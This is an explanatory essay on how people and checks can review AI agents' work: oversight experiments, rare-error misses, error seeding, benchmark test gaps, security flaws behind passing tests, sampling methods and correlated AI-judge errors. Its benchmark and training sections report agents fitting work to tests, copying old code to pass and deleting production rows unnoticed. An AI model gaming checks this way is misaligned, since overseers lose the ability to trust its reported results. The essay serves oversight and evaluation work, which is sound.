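Wu's reader was an expert on the system. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python on six short programming tasks. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read, run and edit it and question the agent before handing over the code. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. They told participants beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions.

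Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

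In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. When participants produced such evidence by testing a specific risk, they recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases (86%). These participants had more trouble finding a test that could show the error than recognising the error afterwards. The five unrecognised cases are still worrying, because a better test would not have helped.

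After 79% of the tasks where participants didn't deal with the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had dealt with it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect after finding it.

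Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Familiarity with a particular kind of failure may matter more, since Mittal and colleagues found that users rated a failure as easier to notice if they had met that kind before.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues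 treat the difference as suggestive.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people judge the work more accurately. The last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

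These are all small experiments with invented tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight has this limitation, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents in their real work. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

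### Errors that hardly ever appear

In the coding study, one task in three had a silent defect. An agent's real work may have an error in one record out of several hundred, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, people looked for a target in pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

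Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of the twenty participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
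| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. When people could correct their answers, the remaining differences were not statistically significant, though ten people are too few to rule out an effect. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Their explanation therefore fits someone who clicks quickly through 200 records better than someone who slowly compares each one with its source.

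Psychologists separate two possible reasons for extra misses. People may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. The standard measures are sensitivity, *d′*, and the decision criterion, *c*:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

*H* is the share of targets that people report, *F* is the share of target-free pictures in which they wrongly report one, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. When half the pictures had a tool and nobody could make corrections, *H* was 0.90 and *F* was 0.007, so sensitivity (*d′*) was about 3.7 and the criterion (*c*) was about 0.6. When 2% of the pictures had a tool, *H* was 0.69 and *F* was 0.0006, so sensitivity was still about 3.7 but the criterion rose to about 1.4. These are rough values calculated from group averages.

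Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. People reviewing an agent's work rarely get such feedback, so many laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

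In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to participants' thoughts drifting from the task.

The effect may be even larger for very rare targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had little practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

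Nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to reading database records. As an illustration, a reviewer who compares 200 new customer records with the old ones has a 45% chance of finding a wrong phone number if they recognise every mismatch. If they miss 30% of mismatches because mismatches are rare, the chance falls to 34%.

A second look is more likely to catch a missed error if the error is easy to see. *Errors in visual search* found that people seemed to miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so looking again has a good chance of finding them. With hard-to-see targets, people were more likely to miss the same ones every time. To catch errors like these, a reviewer needs something that draws attention to them, such as the old and new values side by side.

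### Planting errors to test the reviewer

To count the errors a reviewer missed, someone has to know where they are. Airports therefore test baggage screeners with systems that add a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Regulators in many countries require these systems, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the added images. Some of the combined images look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful.

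The method is the same as mutation testing, with a person in place of the automated check. It also works for AI reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They used the results to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. They also tested it on ChatGPT's own mistakes, because a critic that finds inserted bugs may not find natural ones.

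Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice.

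If planted errors do make people more alert, a test that uses them will overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Planting 20 errors in 200 records means that at least one record in ten contains an error. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people without the correction key found 81% of tools when 10% of pictures contained one, but 69% when only 2% did. A reveal rate measured in a test session may therefore be too high for ordinary checking.

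### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Software testers call this error seeding. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

Suppose an agent has compiled a register of 500 contracts. A colleague plants *S* errors in a copy, and the reviewer reads all of it and finds *s* of them, along with *n* real errors. The unknown is *N*, the number of real errors in the register. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer should find about the same share of each:

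*n / N ≈ s / S*

Rearranging this gives the total, and subtracting the errors already found gives the number that remain:

*N ≈ nS / s*

*remaining ≈ n(S − s) / s*

If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 12 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 12 × 20 / 16 = 15, so about three should remain. The estimate is rough because finding 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true reveal rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. That uncertainty alone means that between about one and nine real errors could remain.

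A worse problem arises if the planted errors are easier to see. Let *r* be the reveal rate for each kind. On average, the method then gives

*estimated total ≈ N × r(real) / r(planted)*

Suppose the colleague planted misspelled names and impossible dates, and the reviewer catches 80% of such errors. The agent's real errors are plausible dates copied from the wrong contract, and the reviewer catches 30% of those. If the register has 40 real errors, the reviewer will find about 12 of them and 16 of the planted ones. These are the same results as before, so the reviewer still estimates 15 real errors and expects to have missed three, when about 28 remain.

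The difference between kinds of error can be much larger than this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the planted defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. If all the planted errors were as easy to fix as the first defect and all the real ones as hard as the second, the estimate would be about a ninth of the true total. If the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones, as Andrews found for faults planted by hand, the estimate will be too high.

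Seeding a check with known errors gives false reassurance if the check cannot reveal the real ones. For example, a reviewer who reads new customer records without the old ones to compare them with might find all 20 garbled names that a colleague planted, but no real errors. The formula would then estimate that no errors remain, even if 300 phone numbers were wrong.

It is safer to plant several kinds of error and estimate each separately. Suppose the 40 real errors in the register are 10 obvious ones and 30 subtle ones, and the colleague plants 20 of each kind. The reviewer finds 18 of the obvious planted errors and nine obvious real ones, which gives an estimate of 10 obvious real errors. They find two of the subtle planted errors and three subtle real ones, which gives an estimate of 30. Both estimates are right, but the second is hardly more than a guess, because finding two out of 20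 is compatible with a reveal rate between about 1% and 32%. The number of subtle real errors could be anywhere from nine to more than 200. With that much uncertainty, the reviewer would do better to compare the register with the original contracts than to plant more errors.

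## Why repeated correction leaves the errors a check cannot see

Reviewers usually send the errors they find back to the agent to fix, then run the same check again. Each round removes errors the check can reveal and leaves the others in place.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors. The check can reveal 60 of them, but it would miss the other 40 however large the sample. In each round, the reviewer finds 90% of the remaining visible errors, and the agent fixes the ones the reviewer found.

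| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After one round | 6 | 40 | 87% |
| After two rounds | 0.6 on average | 40 | 99% |

After one round, the work has 46 errors instead of 100. But the check is now less useful, because it can reveal only six of those 46, or 13%, compared with 60% at the start. A kill rate would not show this decline, because planted errors are as easy to find as before.

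The numbers in the table are for repairs that add no new errors. If one repair in nine created a new hidden error, the 54 repairs in the first round would add six, and 46 of the remaining 52 errors would be hidden. Later rounds would remove any new visible errors, but the hidden ones would accumulate.

The 60 and 40 are invented, and nobody knows the real split for an agent's work. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) offers a rough comparison from ordinary software. The researchers used a language model to list what developers would expect each part of a program to do, then looked for tests of each behaviour. Across ten projects, they estimate that the developers' tests left 17.5% of the listed behaviours unchecked.

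### The pesticide paradox

Boris Beizer described this effect in a 1990 textbook on software testing and called it the "pesticide paradox". He states that every method of finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that it can't catch (quoted by the GitHub user textarcana, 2011, in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*). These bugs need not be subtle in themselves, as in the case of the lost customers.

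Beizer added that tests also wear out because programmers change their habits to avoid the bugs they hear about, and the better the feedback, the sooner the tests stop finding anything. "Tests wear out" is now one of the seven principles in ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which people study to qualify as software testers. ISTQB recommends changing the tests and their data, but notes that repeating the same tests can still be useful, as in automated regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken what used to work.

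### Filtering, fitting and training

Filtering alone can produce the pattern in the table, even if the agent doesn't intend it. An agent that knows nothing about how the reviewer finds errors could fix every reported one as well as possible and still leave all 40 hidden errors.

An agent that knows the tests can also keep changing its work until it passes them, even if the work still doesn't meet the need behind them. People do this too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, cites an experiment in which novice programmers' fixes fit the tests they had been given but not the wider requirement. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on moving a whole program to a different technology. The usual tests check only that the program behaves as before, so an agent can pass them by copying the old code.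 The benchmark therefore includes a separate check that the migration took place.

The third cause is training. If developers reward a model for passing tests, they strengthen whatever behavior led to a pass, including behavior that passes only because the tests have gaps. The model may then behave the same way on new tasks, even if it never sees those tasks' tests.

A passing result looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to fit its work to them, but it doesn't prevent ordinary filtering, because a weak test misses the same errors whether or not the agent can see it.

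### What stronger tests found in coding benchmarks

Researchers have used SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks, to measure how many errors a pass can hide. An agent receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for OpenAI. The agents don't see the tests used to judge their patches, so these studies measure gaps in the tests rather than the effect of repeated correction.

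Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently from the developers'. A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. From the 22, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting these as correct had raised the agents' scores by about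 six percentage points. The true share may be higher, given how many cases they left undecided.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, so it is optimistic to assume that repairs add no new errors. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted coordinates it should have rejected.

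In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, then reviewed by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in either of two lists. The original test removed values from both lists. An agent's patch passed that test but failed when only one list had missing values.

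The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests this weak, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test. Across SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the new tests and the repair together exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

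In March 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues published a larger effort, *SWE-ABS*. They first added tests for code that the existing tests had missed, then had a model write wrong patches that passed every existing test, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Language models wrote the new tests and judged whether the patches meant to be wrong really were, so some of the rejected patches may have been valid solutions. The researchers could strengthen the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a similar share of a sample from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, so harder tasks evidently don't come with better tests.

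The percentages from these three studies measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 15.7% covers only tasks already known to have weak tests. But each new kind of test exposed errors in patches that had passed the old ones.

### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing, and the position in 2026

The problem extends beyond coding. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for tests of agents and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed methods for determining whether an agent had succeeded, and seven had flawed tasks.

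One was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%. A reviewer can look for this flaw by running a check before any work has been done. Another item on the checklist is whether a benchmark checks parts of the final state that the task should not have affected.

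OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). All the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. It chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, which is a sensible way to find wrong rejections. That sample would seldom include tasks whose tests regularly accept wrong patches, so the audit is weak evidence about false passes.

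OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Within eight months, the best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents and a researcher. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other flawed tasks.

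The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that replacing one fixed benchmark with another will keep leading to the same outcome. He wants every published score to come with an account of how people audited the tests and what they found.

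### Security flaws behind passing tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a kind of error that ordinary tests are not designed to find. The researchers gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, the software that organises how a model plans and acts. All seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and they produced 1,030 usable runs.

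The tests checked whether the code was valid Python, whether its parts loaded and had the right structure, and whether it gave the expected results on the available test cases. They did not check whether an attacker could misuse the code. To check for this, the researchers used a security scanner and a score based on risky patterns, such as outside input reaching a dangerous command. These flagged 252 patches that had passed the ordinary tests. The researchers read these patches and confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

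In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command unchanged. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. More harmless inputs would not have exposed the flaw, but a hostile input or a reviewer who read the code for unsafe commands could have.

In 52 of the 170 cases, the agent had added a security weakness to the code. This is more evidence that repairs can create errors the usual check won't reveal. These cases are only partly comparable to lost records, because a security weakness doesn't destroy anything until someone exploits it.

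The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs. This is not a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to explore patterns they had already seen, and the model is old and small. The count also omits any flaw that both the scanner and the risk score missed.

Some of the frameworks included an AI reviewer, which rarely flagged the flaw in the 170 confirmed cases. Those cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed, so they can't show what share of flaws the reviewers caught. Changing frameworks might not have helped much. In 107 of the cases, at least three frameworks had left the same type of weakness in the same task, perhaps because they shared a model.

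### Held-out checks and their costs

A held-out check keeps its cases and results from the agent until the work is final. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, the agent that tries to improve a scientific model has no access to the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with a standard program, not with code the first agent wrote.

A held-out check isn't necessarily independent. Wu and colleagues point out that if the same model writes both the patch and the hidden test, it may misread the request the same way both times. A hidden test may also cover public code that the model saw in training.

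A held-out check also becomes less useful once the agent corrects the errors it reveals. In the example with 46 remaining errors, suppose a held-out check can reveal 20 of the 40 hidden ones. The reviewer finds 18 and the agent fixes them. The work now has 28 errors, 20 of which neither check can reveal. If the work then passes both checks, the reviewer has learned little about those 20 and needs another new check to look for them.

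Holding a check back also means the agent can't use it to improve the work. Wu and colleagues cite a study of small programs in which better tests during repair led to better results on separate tests. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent most of the checks and hold back a few that work differently. For the customer transfer, the agent could get the record counts and format rules, while the reviewer keeps the billing department's customer list.

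Keeping benchmark tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking them, which is why Ganhotra objects to AI companies' private benchmarks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) published 24 of 100 coding tasks and withheld the other 76 so that models would be less likely to learn the answers. Outsiders can inspect the 24 published tasks and their grading programs, which partly answers Ganhotra's objection. Pigott also confirmed that every task's grading program gave full marks to a correct solution and none to unchanged code.

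### New cases and late selection

Changing the cases helps when the fault exists but the old cases don't trigger it, as with the list that had a gap on only one side. The main drawback is the work of writing new cases and deciding the right answers. UTBoost's tests cost about $1.60 per task to generate and took 300 hours to run, after which two people reviewed the disagreements. New tests can also reject valid work. It is better to add new cases to the old ones than to replace them all, because the old cases can show whether a later repair has broken something that used to pass.

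Reviewers can also choose which items to inspect after the work is finished. Suppose a reviewer looks up 200 customers from the old system and finds that one is missing. The agent restores that customer but doesn't look for the cause. If the reviewer looks up the same 200 names again, they will all be there, although 399 other customers are still missing. A fresh random sample of 200 would have about a 55% chance of including at least one of them. If the agent had fixed the cause and restored everyone, neither sample would have any customers missing, but only the fresh one would be evidence that the fix had worked.

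Late selection delays the discovery of errors, which matters if later work depends on the result or if someone is about to switch off the old system. A late check also can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out, so actions like these need a check before they happen.

A new random sample doesn't help if it comes from the same incomplete set of records. Random selection keeps the agent from preparing particular records for inspection, but a reviewer could pick 200 different records from the new system every day for a month and still never draw a lost customer, because the lost customers aren't in that system.

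## Building a sample that can reveal destructive errors

A reviewer who starts from the records the agent delivered has already left out the lost customers. It is safer to start from the ways the work could have destroyed something, and then find a check that would reveal each one:

1. List the ways the work could lose or damage something of value.
2. For each one, name something that would look different if it had happened.
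3. Choose a pool that contains that difference.
4. Have a program check everything it can.
5. Check risky groups by hand, and keep some random picks for surprises.
6. Plant errors in a copy to estimate the reveal rate.
7. Report which errors the review could have found and which it could not.

### A review of the customer records

Before opening any records, the reviewer of the customer transfer could draw up a table like this:

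| Possible loss | What would look different | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| A customer is missing | An old name has no match in the new system | The old customer list |
| A phone number belongs to someone else | The old and new numbers differ | Pairs of old and new records |
| A customer appears twice | Two new records match one old record | The new system |
| The agent damaged other data, such as prices | The data differs from a copy saved before the transfer | The whole database |
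| The agent deleted files outside the database | Some earlier files are gone | A list of files saved before the transfer |

If nobody saved a list of files, the review can't cover the last row. The reviewer still keeps the row because the final report should mention it.

A program then counts the customers and compares the rest of the database with the saved copy. The other data is unchanged, but the customer count has dropped by 400. Those customers may be lost, or the agent may have merged duplicate entries, which would do no harm.

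Google runs automatic checks like these on Gmail every day. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, reports that each check has found real problems and that developers learn about inconsistencies within 24 hours. Engineers tend to abandon checks that reject harmless changes, so Google advises checking only the invariants whose violation would be disastrous for users.

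If both systems used the same customer numbers, a program could also list every missing customer and wrong phone number without sampling. Suppose instead that the new system uses new customer numbers and formats names and addresses differently, so a person has to match the records. The reviewer has time for 200 lookups.

Some customers may be too important to leave to random selection. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. The reviewer could do the same for the ten largest accounts before drawing a sample.

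The reviewer suspects the 2,000 names with unusual characters. One in five of these customers is missing, so 14 random picks from the group, looked up in the new system, have about a 96% chance of including at least one:

*1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96*

With random picks from the whole list, the reviewer would need 748 lookups for a 95% chance.

The other 186 lookups go to random picks from the remaining 98,000 customers. If the reviewer guessed wrong and all 400 losses are in this larger group, the 14 lookups will find nothing, and neither would a sample made up only of unusual names. The 186 random lookups would still have a 53% chance of finding at least one loss, compared with 55% for 200 random picks from the whole list.

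Suppose three of the 14 customers are missing and were not merged with anyone, while the other 186 are all present and their phone numbers seem to match. The PCAOB expects auditors to reconsider their plans when they find more errors than they assumed. Here, the reviewer should stop sampling the unusual names and ask whoever repairs the transfer to account for all 2,000.

To estimate the reveal rate, a colleague makes a disposable copy of the new system, then deletes ten customers and changes 20 phone numbers, choosing only from customers the reviewer will look up. The reviewer notices all ten missing customers but only 16 of the changed numbers, so the reveal rate for wrong numbers is roughly 80%.

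The report could then look like this:

| Possible error | Could the review have found it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing customers with unusual names | Very likely, if one in five was missing | 3 missing out of 14 |
| Other missing customers | Only if there were many | None in 186, so up to 1.6% could be missing |
| Wrong phone numbers | Only if there were many | None noticed in 186, so up to 2% could be wrong |
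| Damage to other data in the database | Yes, a program compared all of it | No changes |
| Deleted files outside the database | No | Not checked |

The 300 wrong phone numbers are still there, and if they all belong to the larger group, this review had only a 37% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,200 lookups. Readers of the report are at least warned that the phone numbers could be wrong. If a wrong number could do serious harm, there is good reason to write a program that can match the records after all.

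Planted errors don't reveal everything a check can miss. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, researchers planted known damage to confirm that their comparison program would detect it. But their main measure of loss counted only specially marked rows, one in every 50. In 19 of 612 runs of one task, agents deleted other production rows without touching a marked one, and the researchers discovered this only by reading transcripts.

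### Getting an error rate from an uneven sample

The reviewer found three missing customers in 200 lookups, or 1.5%. Applying that rate to the whole list would give an estimate of 1,500 lost customers, which is far too high because unusual names made up 7% of the lookups but only 2% of the list.

To correct for this, the reviewer divides 1 by each missing customer's chance of being in the sample and adds up the results:

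*estimated losses = Σ 1/πᵢ*

Here *πᵢ* is the chance that the sample would include customer *i*. For a customer with an unusual name, that chance was 14 in 2,000, so each one found missing represents about 143 missing customers. Three of them give an estimate of about 429 losses, or 0.43% of the list.

The estimate is close to the true figure of 400, partly by luck. Finding three out of 14 is compatible with anywhere from about 90 to 1,000 losses among the unusual names. If one of the other 186 customers had been missing, the estimate would have risen by 527.

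Statisticians call this method the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It works only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends this condition for evaluating AI systems in general. Reviews of deployed systems often don't meet it, because reviewers look at conversations that someone complained about or a program flagged.

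Kawano and colleagues showed this effect using conversations in which users had rated the AI's responses. They selected rejected responses about twice as often as others, then calculated average satisfaction without weights to correct for the uneven selection. As the sample grew, the estimate stayed biased but looked more certain, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

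Sampling each group separately, as the reviewer did, is stratified sampling. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the reviewer should do more lookups in groups that are large or varied. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, is

*nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NⱼSⱼ*

where *n* is the total number of lookups, *Nₕ* is the size of group *h* and *Sₕ* is the standard deviation of the results in it. When each customer is either missing or not, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share missing. If 20% of the unusual names and 0.1% of the others were missing, the rule would give the unusual names 41 of the 200 lookups. Allocating by size alone would give them four.

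The rule requires the error rates, which the reviewer is still trying to find out. If the reviewer assumed that no ordinary customers were missing, the rule would assign zero lookups to that group, and the reviewer would never learn that the assumption was wrong.

Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, often based on a risk score. The reviewer then weights each result by *p/q*, where *p* is the chance of picking that case in an ordinary random draw and *q* is the chance the reviewer used. In the customer review, an unusual name was 3.5 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw, so each missing one counts as 1/3.5 of an error. Three missing names in 200 lookups again give an estimated error rate of 0.43%.

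These methods are much older than AI. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces sampling with unequal chances to a 1943 paper, and the weights that correct for those chances to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined groups with risk scores to estimate how often classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) make mistakes. One classifier read handwritten digits and was wrong about 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the combined method had about one ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. (Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth.)

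On a small set of breast cancer data, the risk score was misleading, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding groups made it clearly better than random sampling. On another set of digits, however, importance sampling alone was more precise than the combination.

### Letting a model choose the cases

A person can guess that accented names are risky, but the weak points in most agent work are less obvious. So researchers have tried using AI models to choose which cases people should check.

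The easiest score to get is the model's own confidence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI text labelling, describes sampling more of the texts the model was unsure about. It also describes training a second model to predict errors, since stated confidence is only a rough guide to them.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking in agents' runs for signs that can be detected without a model, such as error messages or a step count close to the limit. It also recommends looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have taken an unintended shortcut.

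Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much scores help when people can label only some of the responses. In eight comparisons based on human preferences, they grouped responses with similar AI scores and sampled each group in proportion to its size. This reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%.

They also used the scores to decide how many labels each group should get. In tests on 19 question-answering systems, this helped with 13, but the effect ranged from 49.5% less error to 71.7% more. In the worst case, an automatic judge rated the answers in one group as almost certain to be supported by their cited evidence, so the group got five labels instead of 25. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported.

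Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, and when they made the scores less extreme, it fell in 20. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups, which never relies heavily on the model's confidence.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, explain why misplaced confidence is so costly. If the score gives a case a tiny chance of selection and the model is badly wrong about it, that case gets a huge weight whenever it does turn up. Their remedy is to mix the score's choices with random ones:

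*mixed chance = (1 − ρ) × score's chance + ρ × random chance*

Suppose the score gives a case a 0.1% chance of being sampled, while random sampling would give it 2%. Setting *ρ* to one half raises the chance to 1.05% and lowers the weight from 1,000 to about 95. The method estimates from data how much randomness to add, and allows for error in that estimate.

### When the score shares the agent's blind spot

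Weights can correct for a poor risk score only if the sample includes some of the cases whose risk the score underrates. Suppose a model rates the 2,000 names with accented letters as low-risk, so each gets a tenth of the normal chance of selection. The reviewer's chance of finding a lost customer in 200 lookups falls from 55% to about 8%. If half the lookups are instead chosen at random without using the score, the chance is about 36%.

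This kind of failure is likely when the model choosing the cases makes the same mistakes as the agent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, AI judges marked wrong answers they agreed with as correct. As a result, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built to make decisions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

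*EviSearch* (2026) gives an example of a shared omission. Two agents extract data from clinical trials into a table, and people review the cells that the system flags for disagreement. These were 15.6% of the cells and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.0%.

Most of the remaining errors were in cells that both agents had left empty. A reviewer who checked only the cells where the agents disagreed would have missed them. Reviewing the empty cells as well raised accuracy to 98.0%, but people then had to read 63.4% of the table.

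This is the main reason to keep a random share. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agents' runs, sends classifications for a second review if confidence or agreement is low, and also adds some at random. The second reviewer is a model, and *Transect* cautions that agreement between judgments doesn't establish that they are right.

People also need to read cases that the model did not flag, or they can't estimate how many errors it misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Real violations were so rare that the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught were imprecise.

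### Having an AI monitor read everything

Having an AI monitor read every record removes sampling risk, but the monitor still can't recognise a wrong phone number if it sees only the new records.

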